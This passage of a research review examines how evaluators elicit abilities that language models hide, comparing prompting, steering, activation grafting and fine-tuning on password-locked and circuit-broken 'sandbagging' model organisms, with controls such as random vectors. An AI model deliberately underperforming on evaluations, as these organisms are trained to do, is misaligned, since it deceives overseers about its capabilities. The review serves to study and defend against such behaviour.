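so only if w is 0 or 1. It equals the activation of A or C for the same two values and no others. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has no chance of being exactly 0 or 1, so almost surely none of the three prompts reproduces the steered activation. A real model has vastly more prompts, but one can still list them, and a countable list of events with probability zero has a total probability of zero.

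Mishra and colleagues add two kinds of experiment on three small models (0.5 to 1 billion parameters). The first uses SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that reproduces the recorded activation, and moves to the next position. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most a million trials, whereas checking every possible prompt would take 10⁵⁰.

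The SipIt algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. In one case, the researchers steered a model with a vector for an "evil" character as it answered a question about getting ahead at work, and the model recommended sabotaging colleagues. When they forced SipIt to choose the nearest token at each position, it returned the original question, which the unsteered model answered with ordinary career advice. But SipIt searches only prompts of the same length as the original, so this test does not cover longer prompts that describe the character.

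The second experiment used longer prompts. The researchers placed between 1 and 64 questions with steered answers before a test question, and measured how far the resulting activations were from the steered ones. Adding examples did not bring the activations closer, and in the Llama model it moved them further away. Yet with 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often behaved like the steered model. The researchers think this suggests that the two methods work differently inside the model. It is also direct evidence that a prompt can produce similar behaviour from different activations.

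### What the proof leaves open

Because prompts produce only countably many activations, the theorem applies to almost any change to an activation, however small. If a researcher adds a random vector of length 0.000000001, almost surely no prompt produces the resulting activation, even though the model's answers would be the same. So we can't tell whether a vector brings out a new ability or does nothing just by showing that no prompt produces the same activation.

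The argument is also somewhat weaker on real computers, which round numbers. If each of the 3,584 numbers in a Qwen2.5-7B activation is stored in 16 bits, an activation has at most 2⁵⁷³⁴⁴ possible values. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, there are more prompts of 3,400 tokens than that, so some of them must share an activation at their last token. Counting alone therefore no longer rules out a prompt that reproduces a given steered activation, though it doesn't show that one exists. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover rounding. Their SipIt and many-example tests gave similar results on a model whose numbers were rounded to 4 bits.

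More importantly for an evaluator, different activations can lead to the same answer. For example, the theorem implies that Zhang and Viteri's vector should put the model into states that no prompt reproduces, yet simply asking the model to think step by step scores within 2 points of the vector on average.

So the proof can't establish that steering reaches a level of performance that prompts don't. It does show that we can't treat a steered activation as an exact copy of one a prompt would produce, which bears on whether an ability seen only under steering belongs to the model. Mishra and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether a prompt could produce nearly the same activation.

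*Steer Like the LLM* offers some evidence that steering can closely match the effect of a prompt on a model's activations. In Llama 3.2 3B, the paper compared the activations produced by a prompt that encourages flattery with those produced by steering designed to imitate it, and with those produced by reworded versions of the prompt. From layer 10 onwards, steering came closer to the original prompt's activations than the reworded prompts did.

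## Testing the methods on models made to hide an ability

When a steering vector does no better than a good prompt on an ordinary model, the vector may have failed, or the model may have had no further ability to elicit. Password-locked models remove this ambiguity because researchers know which ability is hidden and can measure how much of it each method recovers. On these models, some forms of steering work as well as fine-tuning. But in many of them the hiding is evident before any steering, and brief extra training can produce a lock that most steering fails to break.

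### How researchers build and grade a locked model

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024. They collected a weak model's answers to ordinary prompts and a strong model's answers to similar prompts with a password at both ends. They then trained the strong model's base version on the combined set

D = {(x, y_weak)} ∪ {(password + x + password, y_strong)}

where x is a prompt and y is the answer to imitate. For programming problems, for example, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to write code like Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters, whenever the password was missing. An evaluator without the password sees a plausible but poor attempt, much as a model without the skill would produce.

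Researchers often report a method's result as the share it recovers of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores:

R = (a − a_locked) / (a_unlocked − a_locked)

Here, a is the accuracy the method reaches without the password. If a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 65% when steered, R is 75%. R is above 100% if the method gives a higher score than the password does, and negative if it gives a lower score than the locked model's.

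### What opened the locks in 2024

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide their ability in programming, competition mathematics, MMLU questions and explaining the errors in a piece of code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer is a single letter, which conveys little information and is easy to memorise.

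Poor demonstrations limited the locked models' scores, however many were used. Answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below their unlocked scores. An evaluator would face the same problem with a model more capable than any available teacher.

Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others. Even when each subject had its own password, 512 demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in the rest, though less evenly on MMLU. Demonstrations from a subject outside the locked set restored much less performance.

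The researchers also tried reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the model's ability to program and explain errors. It did worse on mathematics because a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely produces a correct solution for training to reinforce.

These experiments provide little evidence about prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist clever prompts, and they consider the models poorly suited to testing prompting methods. Le and colleagues cite later work by He, Duddu and Asokan as evidence that such locks resist prompting only weakly.

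### The Elicitation Game

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They tested ordinary password-locked models and a harder type they made with circuit breaking, extra training that pushes the model's activations away from their usual values whenever the password is missing.

Le and colleagues reported that the outcome depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions, both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the hidden knowledge, but adding a steering vector failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

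*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) describes the steering result more narrowly, reporting only that steering largely failed on the circuit-broken models. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, and a model organism is a model that researchers build to show a problem they want to study.) The same three researchers wrote both summaries, so the safer conclusion to draw from them is that steering largely failed on the circuit-broken models.

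For their own circuit-broken models, Tan and colleagues first trained an ordinary password lock. They then trained the middle half of the layers for another 300 steps to minimise

α · mean(max(0, cos(h, h⁰))) + mean(‖h − h⁰‖²)

where h is an activation and h⁰ is its value before this second stage. The first mean covers prompts without the password. It falls to zero when each activation is at right angles to its old direction or points away from it. The other mean covers prompts with the password and keeps their activations where they were.

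### Grafting on eleven locked models

In August 2026, Le and colleagues challenged the earlier conclusion about steering by grafting a coordinate instead of adding a vector. They trained password locks into eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested the models on school science questions.

They fitted a direction at each layer from about 40 questions, each asked with and without the password. Then they picked five layers to graft, one at a time. At each stage, they added the layer that most reduced

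L = (1/n) Σ KL(p_honest ‖ p_grafted)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match. Here it compares the model's answer probabilities when it has the password to its probabilities when it has the graft but no password. The procedure needs the honest runs but no answer key.

The table shows the share of the gap that each method recovered on held-out questions. The right column gives the result of setting the coordinate to zero.

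| Model | Gap in points | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 | 98% | 102% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 | 98% | 101% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 98% | 100% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94 | 101% | 101% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | 99% | 103% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 101% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82 | 96% | 92% | 68% |
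| Gemma-2-2B | 82 | 98% | 90% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 99% | 102% | 74% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 96 | 100% | 100% | 101% |

Grafting averaged 98% and fine-tuning 99%. Random directions recovered almost nothing in any of the models, and adding random noise to the weights never recovered more than 3%, so disturbing a model at random is not enough to unlock its hidden ability.

The choice of layers also mattered. In a separate comparison on Llama 3 8B, grafting five chosen layers recovered the whole gap, while grafting five random layers recovered 74% of it. Grafting all of the roughly 23 candidate layers recovered only 45%, presumably because so many edits damage the computation that produces the answer.

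Le and colleagues also tested the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Grafting recovered nearly all of the gap on two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B. Since it recovered 99% on Le and colleagues' own locked Gemma-2-9B, the base model can't explain the lower figure. The two tests differed in how the researchers trained the lock and in the questions they asked.

For code, the researchers used locks that make a model imitate a weaker model's programs. Grafting recovered 99%, 92% and 105% of the gap on three programming models. On Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered 39% and lowered the model's score by 22 points when applied with the password present. Setting the coordinate to zero recovered over 90% on two of the programming models, which suggests that those locks were fairly simple. The researchers also had to run the models on correct solutions to fit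 the directions.

The comparison with fine-tuning is biased toward grafting, because grafting relied on the password, while fine-tuning used only correct answers. With a few unlocked examples from school science, grafting recovered about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. Without the password, it recovered only about 28%. The eleven results therefore show that a small edit can unlock the hidden ability, but they do not show that an evaluator could find that edit.

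### Where a graft works and where it fails

Tan and colleagues studied why a graft succeeds at one layer and fails at another. They built 48 locked models from three base models, using instructions, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking. A graft at a single layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of the 33 models made without circuit breaking, but in none of the 15 made with it.

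They propose that early layers write a signal to underperform along one direction of the residual stream, and that a later layer reads the signal and settles on an answer. A graft at layer ℓ should then work if

last write ≤ ℓ ≤ first commitment to an answer

Suppose layer 15 is the last to write the signal, and the model's answer starts to become fixed after layer 22. A graft at layer 10 removes the signal, but later layers write it back. A graft at layer 18 removes it in time. A graft at layer 25 is too late, because the wrong answer is already stored in a part of the activation that the graft doesn't change.

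The rule roughly fits the data. In one locked Llama 3 8B, the writes peaked at layer 15 and the answer began to settle near layer 22, but grafts worked from layer 11 to layer 19. Across the 33 models, the layer with the strongest write predicted the best layer for a graft fairly well (correlation 0.84).

Circuit breaking closes this window, because each of the middle layers changes the signal and the rest of the activation together. On their own circuit-broken models, Le and colleagues' grafts scored −11%, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. On the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting seemed to recover 89% when Le and colleagues compared only the scores of the answer letters. But the model's text was often incoherent when it wrote freely, and they put the real recovery at 35%.

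Tan and colleagues did unlock the circuit-broken models another way. They ran the model on the password, saved the keys and values that its attention heads computed, and inserted them into runs without the password. This closed the whole gap in every model they tried it on. But they prove that the method gives exactly the same answers as putting the password in the prompt, so it was expected to work.

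Their tests with wrong passwords are more revealing. The real password was "DEPLOYMENT-7731" between two vertical bars, but saved keys and values from "DEPLOYMENT-0000" worked just as well, and so did those from "GALVANIZE-9137", as long as the bars were there. The proof applies to any text in the password's place, so typing either string into the prompt should also have unlocked the model. An evaluator who guessed the format would not have needed access to the model's internals.

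### Replacing honest activations with labels

Activation Flow, which appeared in September 2026, removes grafting's need for honest runs. Tan and colleagues use the locked model and a few questions with known answers to calculate activations that would make the model answer correctly.

On a four-choice question, the model gives each letter a score, called a logit, and chooses the letter with the highest logit.

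1. For each labelled question, keep the logits of the wrong letters and set the correct letter's logit to 5 above the highest of them. If the logits for A to D are (2, 6, 3, 1) and A is correct, the target is (11, 6, 3, 1).
2. Choose a layer and look for one vector x that moves all the questions towards their targets when added to the activation at each question's last token.
3. Calculate the Jacobian J of the logits with respect to x. With 40 questions, J has 160 rows, and in Qwen2.5-7B it has 3,584 columns.
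4. Change x so that the logits move a fortieth of the way to the targets, recalculate J, and repeat until 40 steps are done. Each step also corrects the error left by the previous ones.
5. Build a graft from the shifted activations as if they came from honest runs. Do this at every layer and keep the layer with the highest accuracy on the labelled questions.

In step 4, the researchers need a small change Δx that satisfies

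J Δx = Δγ

where Δγ is the required change in the logits. This gives 160 equations in 3,584 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions. The obvious choice is the shortest one. To find it, the researchers split J into 160 pairs of directions, a step called singular value decomposition. Moving x by one unit along the direction vₐ changes the logits by σₐ along the paired direction uₐ, so the shortest solution is

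Δx = Σₐ (⟨uₐ,Δγ⟩ / σₐ) vₐ

Dividing by σₐ makes the shift very large when σₐ is small. Suppose J has only two pairs, with σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 0.1, and the logits must change by 5 along each of u₁ and u₂. The formula moves x by 0.5 along v₁ and by 50 along v₂. Almost all of the shift is then along v₂, which barely affects these logits, and the shift may have large and unpredictable effects on the answers to other questions.

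Tan and colleagues suspect that the weak directions reflect quirks of the labelled questions, so they keep only the five terms with the largest σₐ. They chose to keep five before running the experiments. This version usually misses the targets but does much better on new questions. With 40 labels, the full solution averaged 92% on the labelled questions and 61% on the test. With five directions, the averages were 84% and 85%, so this version hardly overfitted.

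They tested three models, each with an instruction to answer wrongly and with a password lock trained as a LoRA adapter. The table gives accuracy on 100 school science questions after using 40 labels.

| Model and lock | Locked | Unlocked | Graft from honest runs | Five directions | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction | 4% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 0% | 94% | 95% | 93% | 92% |
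| Llama 3 8B, instruction | 14% | 93% | 91% | 92% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 2% | 89% | 91% | 88% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction | 6% | 88% | 75% | 69% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 2% | 91% | 2% | 72% | 42% |

Averaged over the six models, the five-direction version raised accuracy from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the same labels reached 88%, and the unlocked models scored 92%. Accuracy was lower with fewer labels, averaging about 59% with 4 and 72% with 10. The edits also worked on OpenBookQA, a different set of science questions, where Activation Flow averaged 68% and fine-tuning 73%.

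A steering vector fitted to a single question on the Qwen model with the trained lock mostly pushed the model towards that question's answer letter. The model then gave that letter for 65 of the 100 test questions.

The direction Activation Flow finds is nearly at right angles to the one taken from honest runs, with a median absolute cosine similarity of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. Yet the two grafts reached similar accuracy at the same layer on three of the locked models. This is possible because 40 questions set targets for only 160 logits, which leaves a 3,424-dimensional set of vectors in Qwen that would all meet them. A successful vector therefore need not reverse the change that locked the model. On the trained Mistral lock, the graft from honest runs had no effect, but Activation Flow reached 72% accuracy.

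This is the most useful of the steering results for an evaluator, because the method requires only an answer key and access to the model's internals. But fine-tuning requires little more and did slightly better. An evaluator would also have to check that the steering method does not raise the scores of models that hide nothing.

### Simple prompts against fine-tuning

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods on locked Mistral models built by Hofstätter and colleagues. The prompts either included five solved examples or supplied the start of the model's answer.

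They also tried an edit of their own. They treated attention heads as a network, with links between heads whose outputs vary together, and found that underperforming models had fewer links within groups of related heads. They selected the heads that lost the most links and replaced each head's output z with

g z + u ⟨v,z⟩

Training uses correct answers to adjust the number g and the vectors u and v. It starts with g and u at zero, which switches the head off. The table gives accuracy.

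| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Supplied start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Trained edit of selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

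On the ordinary password locks, both prompts did far better than fine-tuning. On the circuit-broken models, a prompt worked best for the base version and the trained edit worked best for the chat version.

Fine-tuning did poorly here, unlike in the earlier studies, and the choice of training examples may explain why. Niyigaba and colleagues say they took their demonstrations from MMLU, while Hofstätter and colleagues had locked the models on questions about hazardous knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from outside the locked subjects are not very effective.

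The methods also had no consistent ranking on larger models that were only instructed to underperform. On MMLU, five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B to 73.0%, compared with 63.6% for full fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 20.0% with the examples and 74.5% with LoRA fine-tuning. An evaluator who tries only one method can miss most of a model's ability, even if that method is fine-tuning.

### Why these locks may be too easy

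A model with no knowledge of the subject should score about 25% on a four-choice test. The six models in the Activation Flow experiments averaged 5% when locked. Someone guessing at random on 100 questions has less than a one in a million chance of getting five or fewer right. A model can avoid the correct answer this reliably only if it can identify it, so an evaluator could tell that the model was hiding knowledge before steering it.

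For the trained locks in that experiment, the training target without the password was always the letter after the correct one, with A following D. If a model learned this rule well, an evaluator could recover most of its hidden accuracy by moving each answer back one letter.

Most of the grafting results have the same weakness. Le and colleagues describe the locked scores as near chance, but by their own figures the scores were lower than that. A gap of 98 points means the locked score was at most 2%, and even the smallest of the eleven gaps, 77 points, means it was at most 23%.

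A lock that makes a model imitate a weaker one is a fairer test because the low score looks like a real lack of skill. Le and colleagues' programming locks work this way, as does the mathematics lock on which Mack's unsupervised search closed about a third of the gap.

A more basic problem is that researchers add most of these locks to a finished model with a little extra training. This leaves the ability intact, and the lock may be only a simple switch. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the abilities they hid may also be unusually easy to elicit, since they had just trained their models to perform well on the task. When elicitation fails on a model that wasn't made to hide anything, the ability could be one that the model seldom uses or that depends on context in complicated ways.

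One experiment tested part of this concern with small transformers of 18 million parameters, which had to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some learned the task before the lock was added, while others trained with the lock from the start. Fine-tuning eventually unlocked the models locked from the start, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations. This is reassuring about fine-tuning, but the experiment didn't include steering.

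Le and colleagues found that steering can fail on models that learned to hide an ability through reinforcement learning. When the models answered with a single letter, grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three model families. Other models learned to underperform while writing freely. In three of four such training runs, grafting could not restore the ability without damaging the text. Tasks such as breaking into a network require long outputs, so this failure matters more for safety testing than the successes on multiple-choice questions.

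### What evaluators use in practice

Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned to use fine-tuning to elicit abilities in their evaluations. Anthropic had already fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to test its knowledge of dangerous weapons and hacking skills. Greenblatt and colleagues consider this weaker evidence than it may seem, because training on a weaker model's answers often left their own locked models well below their full ability.

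Some of the clearest gains evaluators have reported since then came from methods other than fine-tuning and steering. AISI's cybersecurity results in 2026 improved when testers allowed more tokens per task, and Petrov and Volkov's results in 2025 improved with better software around the model. These methods help a model that is trying to succeed, but they don't obviously protect against one that deliberately underperforms.

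## Finding an ability in training before prompts can reach it

Researchers deliberately hid the abilities of password-locked models, but an ability may also be hard to reach because a model is only partway through training. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed small image generators through training. Editing the models' internal representations brought out an ability about 2,000 training steps before ordinary inputs did, but exaggerated inputs brought it out just as early.

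### An experiment with coloured circles

The models were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in stages until an image is left. Their input was a few numbers, rather than text, that gave a circle's size and its colour as amounts of red, green and blue. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but none of small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a model had to combine a size and a colour that it had never seen together.

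Park and colleagues saved copies of the models during training, called checkpoints, and prompted each one for small blue circles. A separate classifier judged the size and colour of the results. When red and blue were hard to tell apart, the models produced the right size first, drawing small red circles. Later their output turned suddenly towards blue. The researchers suspected that by the time of this turn the models could already vary size and colour independently, even though the ordinary input still produced the wrong image.

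They tested this by asking for the image in three ways.

- **Ordinary input.** They used a blue typical of the training images, (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).
- **Exaggerated input.** They tried stronger blues, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).
- **Internal edit.** They changed the vector h that the model computes from the ordinary input.

The edit was

h′ = h + αh_blue − βh_large

where h_blue is the part of h that lies along a direction for "blue", and h_large is the part along a direction for "large". The edit therefore rescales coordinates that h already has, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation. If h has a coordinate of 2 along the blue direction and α is 4, the new coordinate is 10. If its coordinate along the large direction is 3 and β is 0.5, the new one is 1.5, provided the two directions are at right angles.

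| Way of asking | Settings tried | Runs in which it worked | When it began to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 1 | Some of 5 | About 8,000 steps |
| Exaggerated input | 5 | All 5 | About 6,000 steps |
| Internal edit | 16 | All 5 | About 6,000 steps |

The comparison is uneven because the ordinary input had one attempt at each checkpoint and the alternatives had several. The five exaggerated settings included the ordinary blue, so their best score could hardly be lower than the ordinary input's. But luck in picking the best setting can't explain the result, because the same searches failed at earlier checkpoints and began to succeed at about the same step in every run. Classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make a diffusion model follow its input more closely, also began to help only after the turn.

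### Why exaggerated inputs matter

If exaggerated inputs work as early as internal edits, the experiment shows only that ordinary inputs failed. Someone who could set only the colour and size could have found the ability at 6,000 steps by exaggerating them, so steering had no lead over the best available prompt.

The two alternatives were also not fully independent. To find the blue direction, Park and colleagues fed the model the strongest of their exaggerated blues and recorded the vector it computed. The internal edit therefore partly delivered the exaggerated input by another route, so it isn't surprising that both began to work at the same time.

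In another experiment, the researchers removed the word "red" from half of the descriptions of red triangles and then asked the models for blue triangles, which they had never seen. Here too, changing the input was enough to elicit the ability. Exaggerated inputs reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary inputs still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

An exaggerated input is harder to define for a language model, because text has no way to make "blue" bluer. Emphatic wording is a rough equivalent. A closer one is a soft prompt, a set of trained vectors that replaces word vectors at the model's input and need not match any real words. In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) proposes using soft prompts to automate the search for capabilities, and argues that a model trained by gradient descent cannot hide features of its implementation from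 them. That claim seems too strong, because gradients show only the effect of small changes and a search that follows them can get stuck. Like trained steering vectors, soft prompts could also bring in content from the correct answers, and they require access to the model's internals.

### Moving the final embedding module into an earlier checkpoint

Park and colleagues also looked for the part of the model that kept prompts from eliciting the ability. Their models have an embedding module, which converts the colour and size numbers into the vector h, and a larger network that uses h to draw the image. They put the embedding module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints of the same run and left the larger network unchanged.

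In some but not all of the five runs, the combined model drew small blue circles from ordinary input at about the same step at which the exaggerated inputs and internal edits began to work. According to the researchers, the swap worked when the fully trained model could respond to the ordinary input. This makes sense, since a module that never learned to convert "small and blue" correctly would not help an earlier checkpoint.

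The successful runs suggest that the larger network could draw the image by about step 6,000 if it received a suitable vector. The model needed about another 2,000 steps to learn to convert the ordinary input into that vector. The embedding module can't draw, so the drawing ability must have been in the earlier checkpoint. However, the swap supplied a trained part that the earlier model lacked, so it shows only that most of the ability was in place. An evaluator testing a finished model can't make this swap, because there is no later checkpoint to take the part from.

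### Women in hats

For a more realistic test, Park and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as gender, smiling and hats. They trained a model without any images of women in hats. In two million training steps, it never learned to produce them from the ordinary labels and mostly drew women without hats. But after roughly 500,000 steps, it could produce them with an internal edit.

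This is the study's best evidence for steering, because waiting longer did not make the ordinary input work. It also shows that if training stops while an ability is in this state, ordinary inputs to the finished model may never reveal it. But the researchers don't report trying exaggerated inputs in this experiment. The labels were switches set to 0 or 1, and setting the hat switch to 2 would have been an obvious test. Without it, we don't know whether the internal edit was necessary.

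### Tests on language models during training

These image models differ greatly from language models. They had only a handful of input numbers, and the researchers chose which combination to leave out, so they knew what to look for and could check the result with a classifier. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is simple, and they only hypothesize that generative models in general acquire abilities before ordinary prompts reveal them. They also report that exaggerated inputs helped Stable Diffusion v1.4, a much larger image generator, combine concepts, but this again changed the input.

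The nearest parallel to the embedding-module test in language models is *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026). They studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters from Pythia, an openly available family with checkpoints from throughout training. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied with the random starting weights, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

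Baherwani and colleagues then ran the first successful checkpoint on a prompt and recorded how much attention each head paid to each earlier token. Imposing these patterns on up to 16 heads in the preceding checkpoint recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. This suggests that the earlier model could already use the information once its heads attended to the right tokens. But in a copying task, a pattern that points to the token to copy comes close to giving the answer, and here the patterns came from a model that had already solved the problem.

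*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) shows another way such tests can mislead. Pythia models were given sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Across three model sizes, copying one attention head's weights from the fully trained model into the checkpoint at this low point recovered 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement.

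In the same early checkpoint, the researchers replaced the activation at the second "John" with one from a sentence that had a different name there. The correct name's average logit lead over the wrong one rose from −0.753 to 0.200. Replacing the activation with random numbers of the same overall size raised the lead to 0.167. So nearly all of the gain came from disrupting a computation that favoured the wrong name, and none of it required a hidden ability to find the right one. In the fully trained model, both replacements lowered the lead from 3.790 to about −0.33. Tests of checkpoints that score below chance need a random control of this kind.

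*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite order from Park and colleagues. The researchers built steering vectors at successive checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter model and found that prompts could make the model express anger before steering could. Steering had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. On four reasoning tests, steering towards correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it only later.

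Some of this delay may come from the method. She and colleagues built their vectors from the first principal component, which did much worse than the difference in means in Im and Li's comparison. They also used the same strength and number of layers in every experiment. Searching for better settings at each checkpoint might have found a working vector earlier. They had also lightly fine-tuned every checkpoint to follow instructions, which probably made the prompts work better. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that steering generally reaches an ability before prompting does.

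None of these three studies repeats the full image-model comparison of ordinary prompts, stronger prompts and an internal edit that uses nothing from a later checkpoint. There is therefore still little evidence that language models pass through a stage where steering works and prompts don't.

### A structure that steering could not release

Finding an ability inside a model does not guarantee that steering can bring it out. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) tested this on a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that had learned to estimate cause and effect in invented worlds. Each prompt contained some records of how variables varied together and others of what happened when someone deliberately changed one of them.

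A variable's correlation with an outcome could point in the opposite direction from its causal effect. For example, people who take more of a medicine may be sicker on average even though it helps, because illness leads them to take it. When asked what would happen if someone changed the variable, the model often followed the misleading correlation, yet a classifier could read information about the true causal structure from the model's activations.

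*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026), an earlier study of the same model, found that removing the correlational records from the prompt brought out the ability. The model then got the direction of the effect right in seven of nine worlds. Doubling the number of records from deliberate changes while keeping the misleading correlational ones did not help. The same study shows that an ability can also fade during training. A related model that saw only correlational records in its prompts had some skill at answering causal questions at 2,000 steps, but by 20,000 it had gone back to following the correlations.

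Before collecting data for the later study, Xun preregistered the tests, including every threshold and the wording of the possible conclusions. To locate the suppression, Xun first replaced the activations at the correlational records in two middle layers with activations from a matching run without the suppression. This restored 89% of the change in behaviour, measured on the 48 suitable worlds out of 608. But like grafting, this method needs a run that already shows the ability.

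Xun then built a system that had to work without that help. It added a vector only when a detector signalled that the model needed steering. The detector raised no false alarms on the validation worlds. In the final test, it triggered on none of the 2,400 answers that needed steering and on about 7% of those that did not. The system therefore gave the same answers as the unsteered model in all 2,400 cases. Xun at first took this as evidence that the vector was useless, but then checked the records and found that the system had never added it in those cases.

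With the detector removed, the system steered every answer. The vector was the average difference between the activations with the correlational evidence blanked out and with it present, calculated separately for each prompt. To score the result, Xun fitted the line

estimated effect = a × true effect + b

A perfect model would have a = 1 and b = 0, and the preregistered target was to bring b down to 0.08 or less.

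| Steering strength | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.824 | 0.382 |
| 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.264 |

Steering reduced both a and b by about 31% at full strength and about 18% at half strength. These similar falls suggest that the vector made all the model's estimates smaller without correcting their direction. Full-strength steering also corrected the model's answer in one world and spoiled it in another, which fits this explanation. Xun describes the fall in b more favorably, as movement in the right direction that stops well short of the target.

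Xun's experiment is much narrower than its conclusion that no linear edit at this location can release the ability. Xun tested two ways of calculating a vector, with no strength above 1, and did not test a graft or a vector trained on correct answers. The vector was also averaged over all the tokens in the correlational records, while the successful transplant replaced each token's activation separately, so the averaging may have lost the information that mattered. The experiment also used only one very small model, trained on artificial data.

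*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) provides related evidence from larger language models. One direction in the activations separated fake items from real ones perfectly, but a different direction changed the model's behaviour. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. An evaluator who can read an ability from a model's activations therefore still has to find an edit that makes the model use it. In Xun's model, deleting the misleading records from the prompt worked better than any vector tried.

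## Checking whether the intervention supplied the ability

When a steering vector raises a model's score well above its score with the best prompt, the evaluator has to find out whether the model already had the ability or got it from the vector. No single experiment settles this, but several easy checks each rule out a different explanation.

### Random vectors of equal length

The simplest check is to replace the steering vector with a random one of the same length, at the same layer and tokens. If random vectors raise the score about as much, the gain comes from disturbing the model rather than from the chosen direction. In the early Pythia checkpoint that favoured the wrong name, for example, random numbers helped almost as much as a meaningful replacement.

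The comparison is fair only if the random vectors get the same search over layers and strengths. If b of m random vectors do at least as well as the real one, the probability of so good a result by luck is about

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

so a vector that beats all of 99 random ones has p = 0.01.

Most steering vectors should easily beat random vectors. With 3,584 numbers per activation, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/√3584, or 0.017. A random vector of length 5 therefore moves the activation by only about 0.08 along a direction the model uses. Comparing against random vectors also can't detect content that the steering vector itself supplied. If C is the most common correct answer, a vector that pushes the model towards C will also beat random vectors.

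Random changes sometimes improve the scores of models that aren't hiding any ability. In the AISI-led study *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of two models trained to underperform on certain tests. The best score at any noise level was on average 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where the models were underperforming, and 1.04 times on tasks where they performed well. Picking the best of several noise levels raises this ratio even if noise has no real effect, and the ratios for the two kinds of task overlapped too much to tell them apart reliably.

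### Held-out items and a second dataset

Testing on held-out items shows whether the vector merely stored the answers to the questions used to build it. It doesn't reveal shortcuts that work throughout a dataset. If the people who wrote the questions tended to make the correct option the longest, a vector that steers the model towards long options will raise its score on the held-out items too. A second dataset by different writers is likely to lack that flaw.

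Held-out items are useless for this check if they repeat the training examples. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most of the models then won nearly every game. The models' opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by replaying the moves it had seen. The training supplied the ability here, and testing against an opponent that varied its moves would have revealed this.

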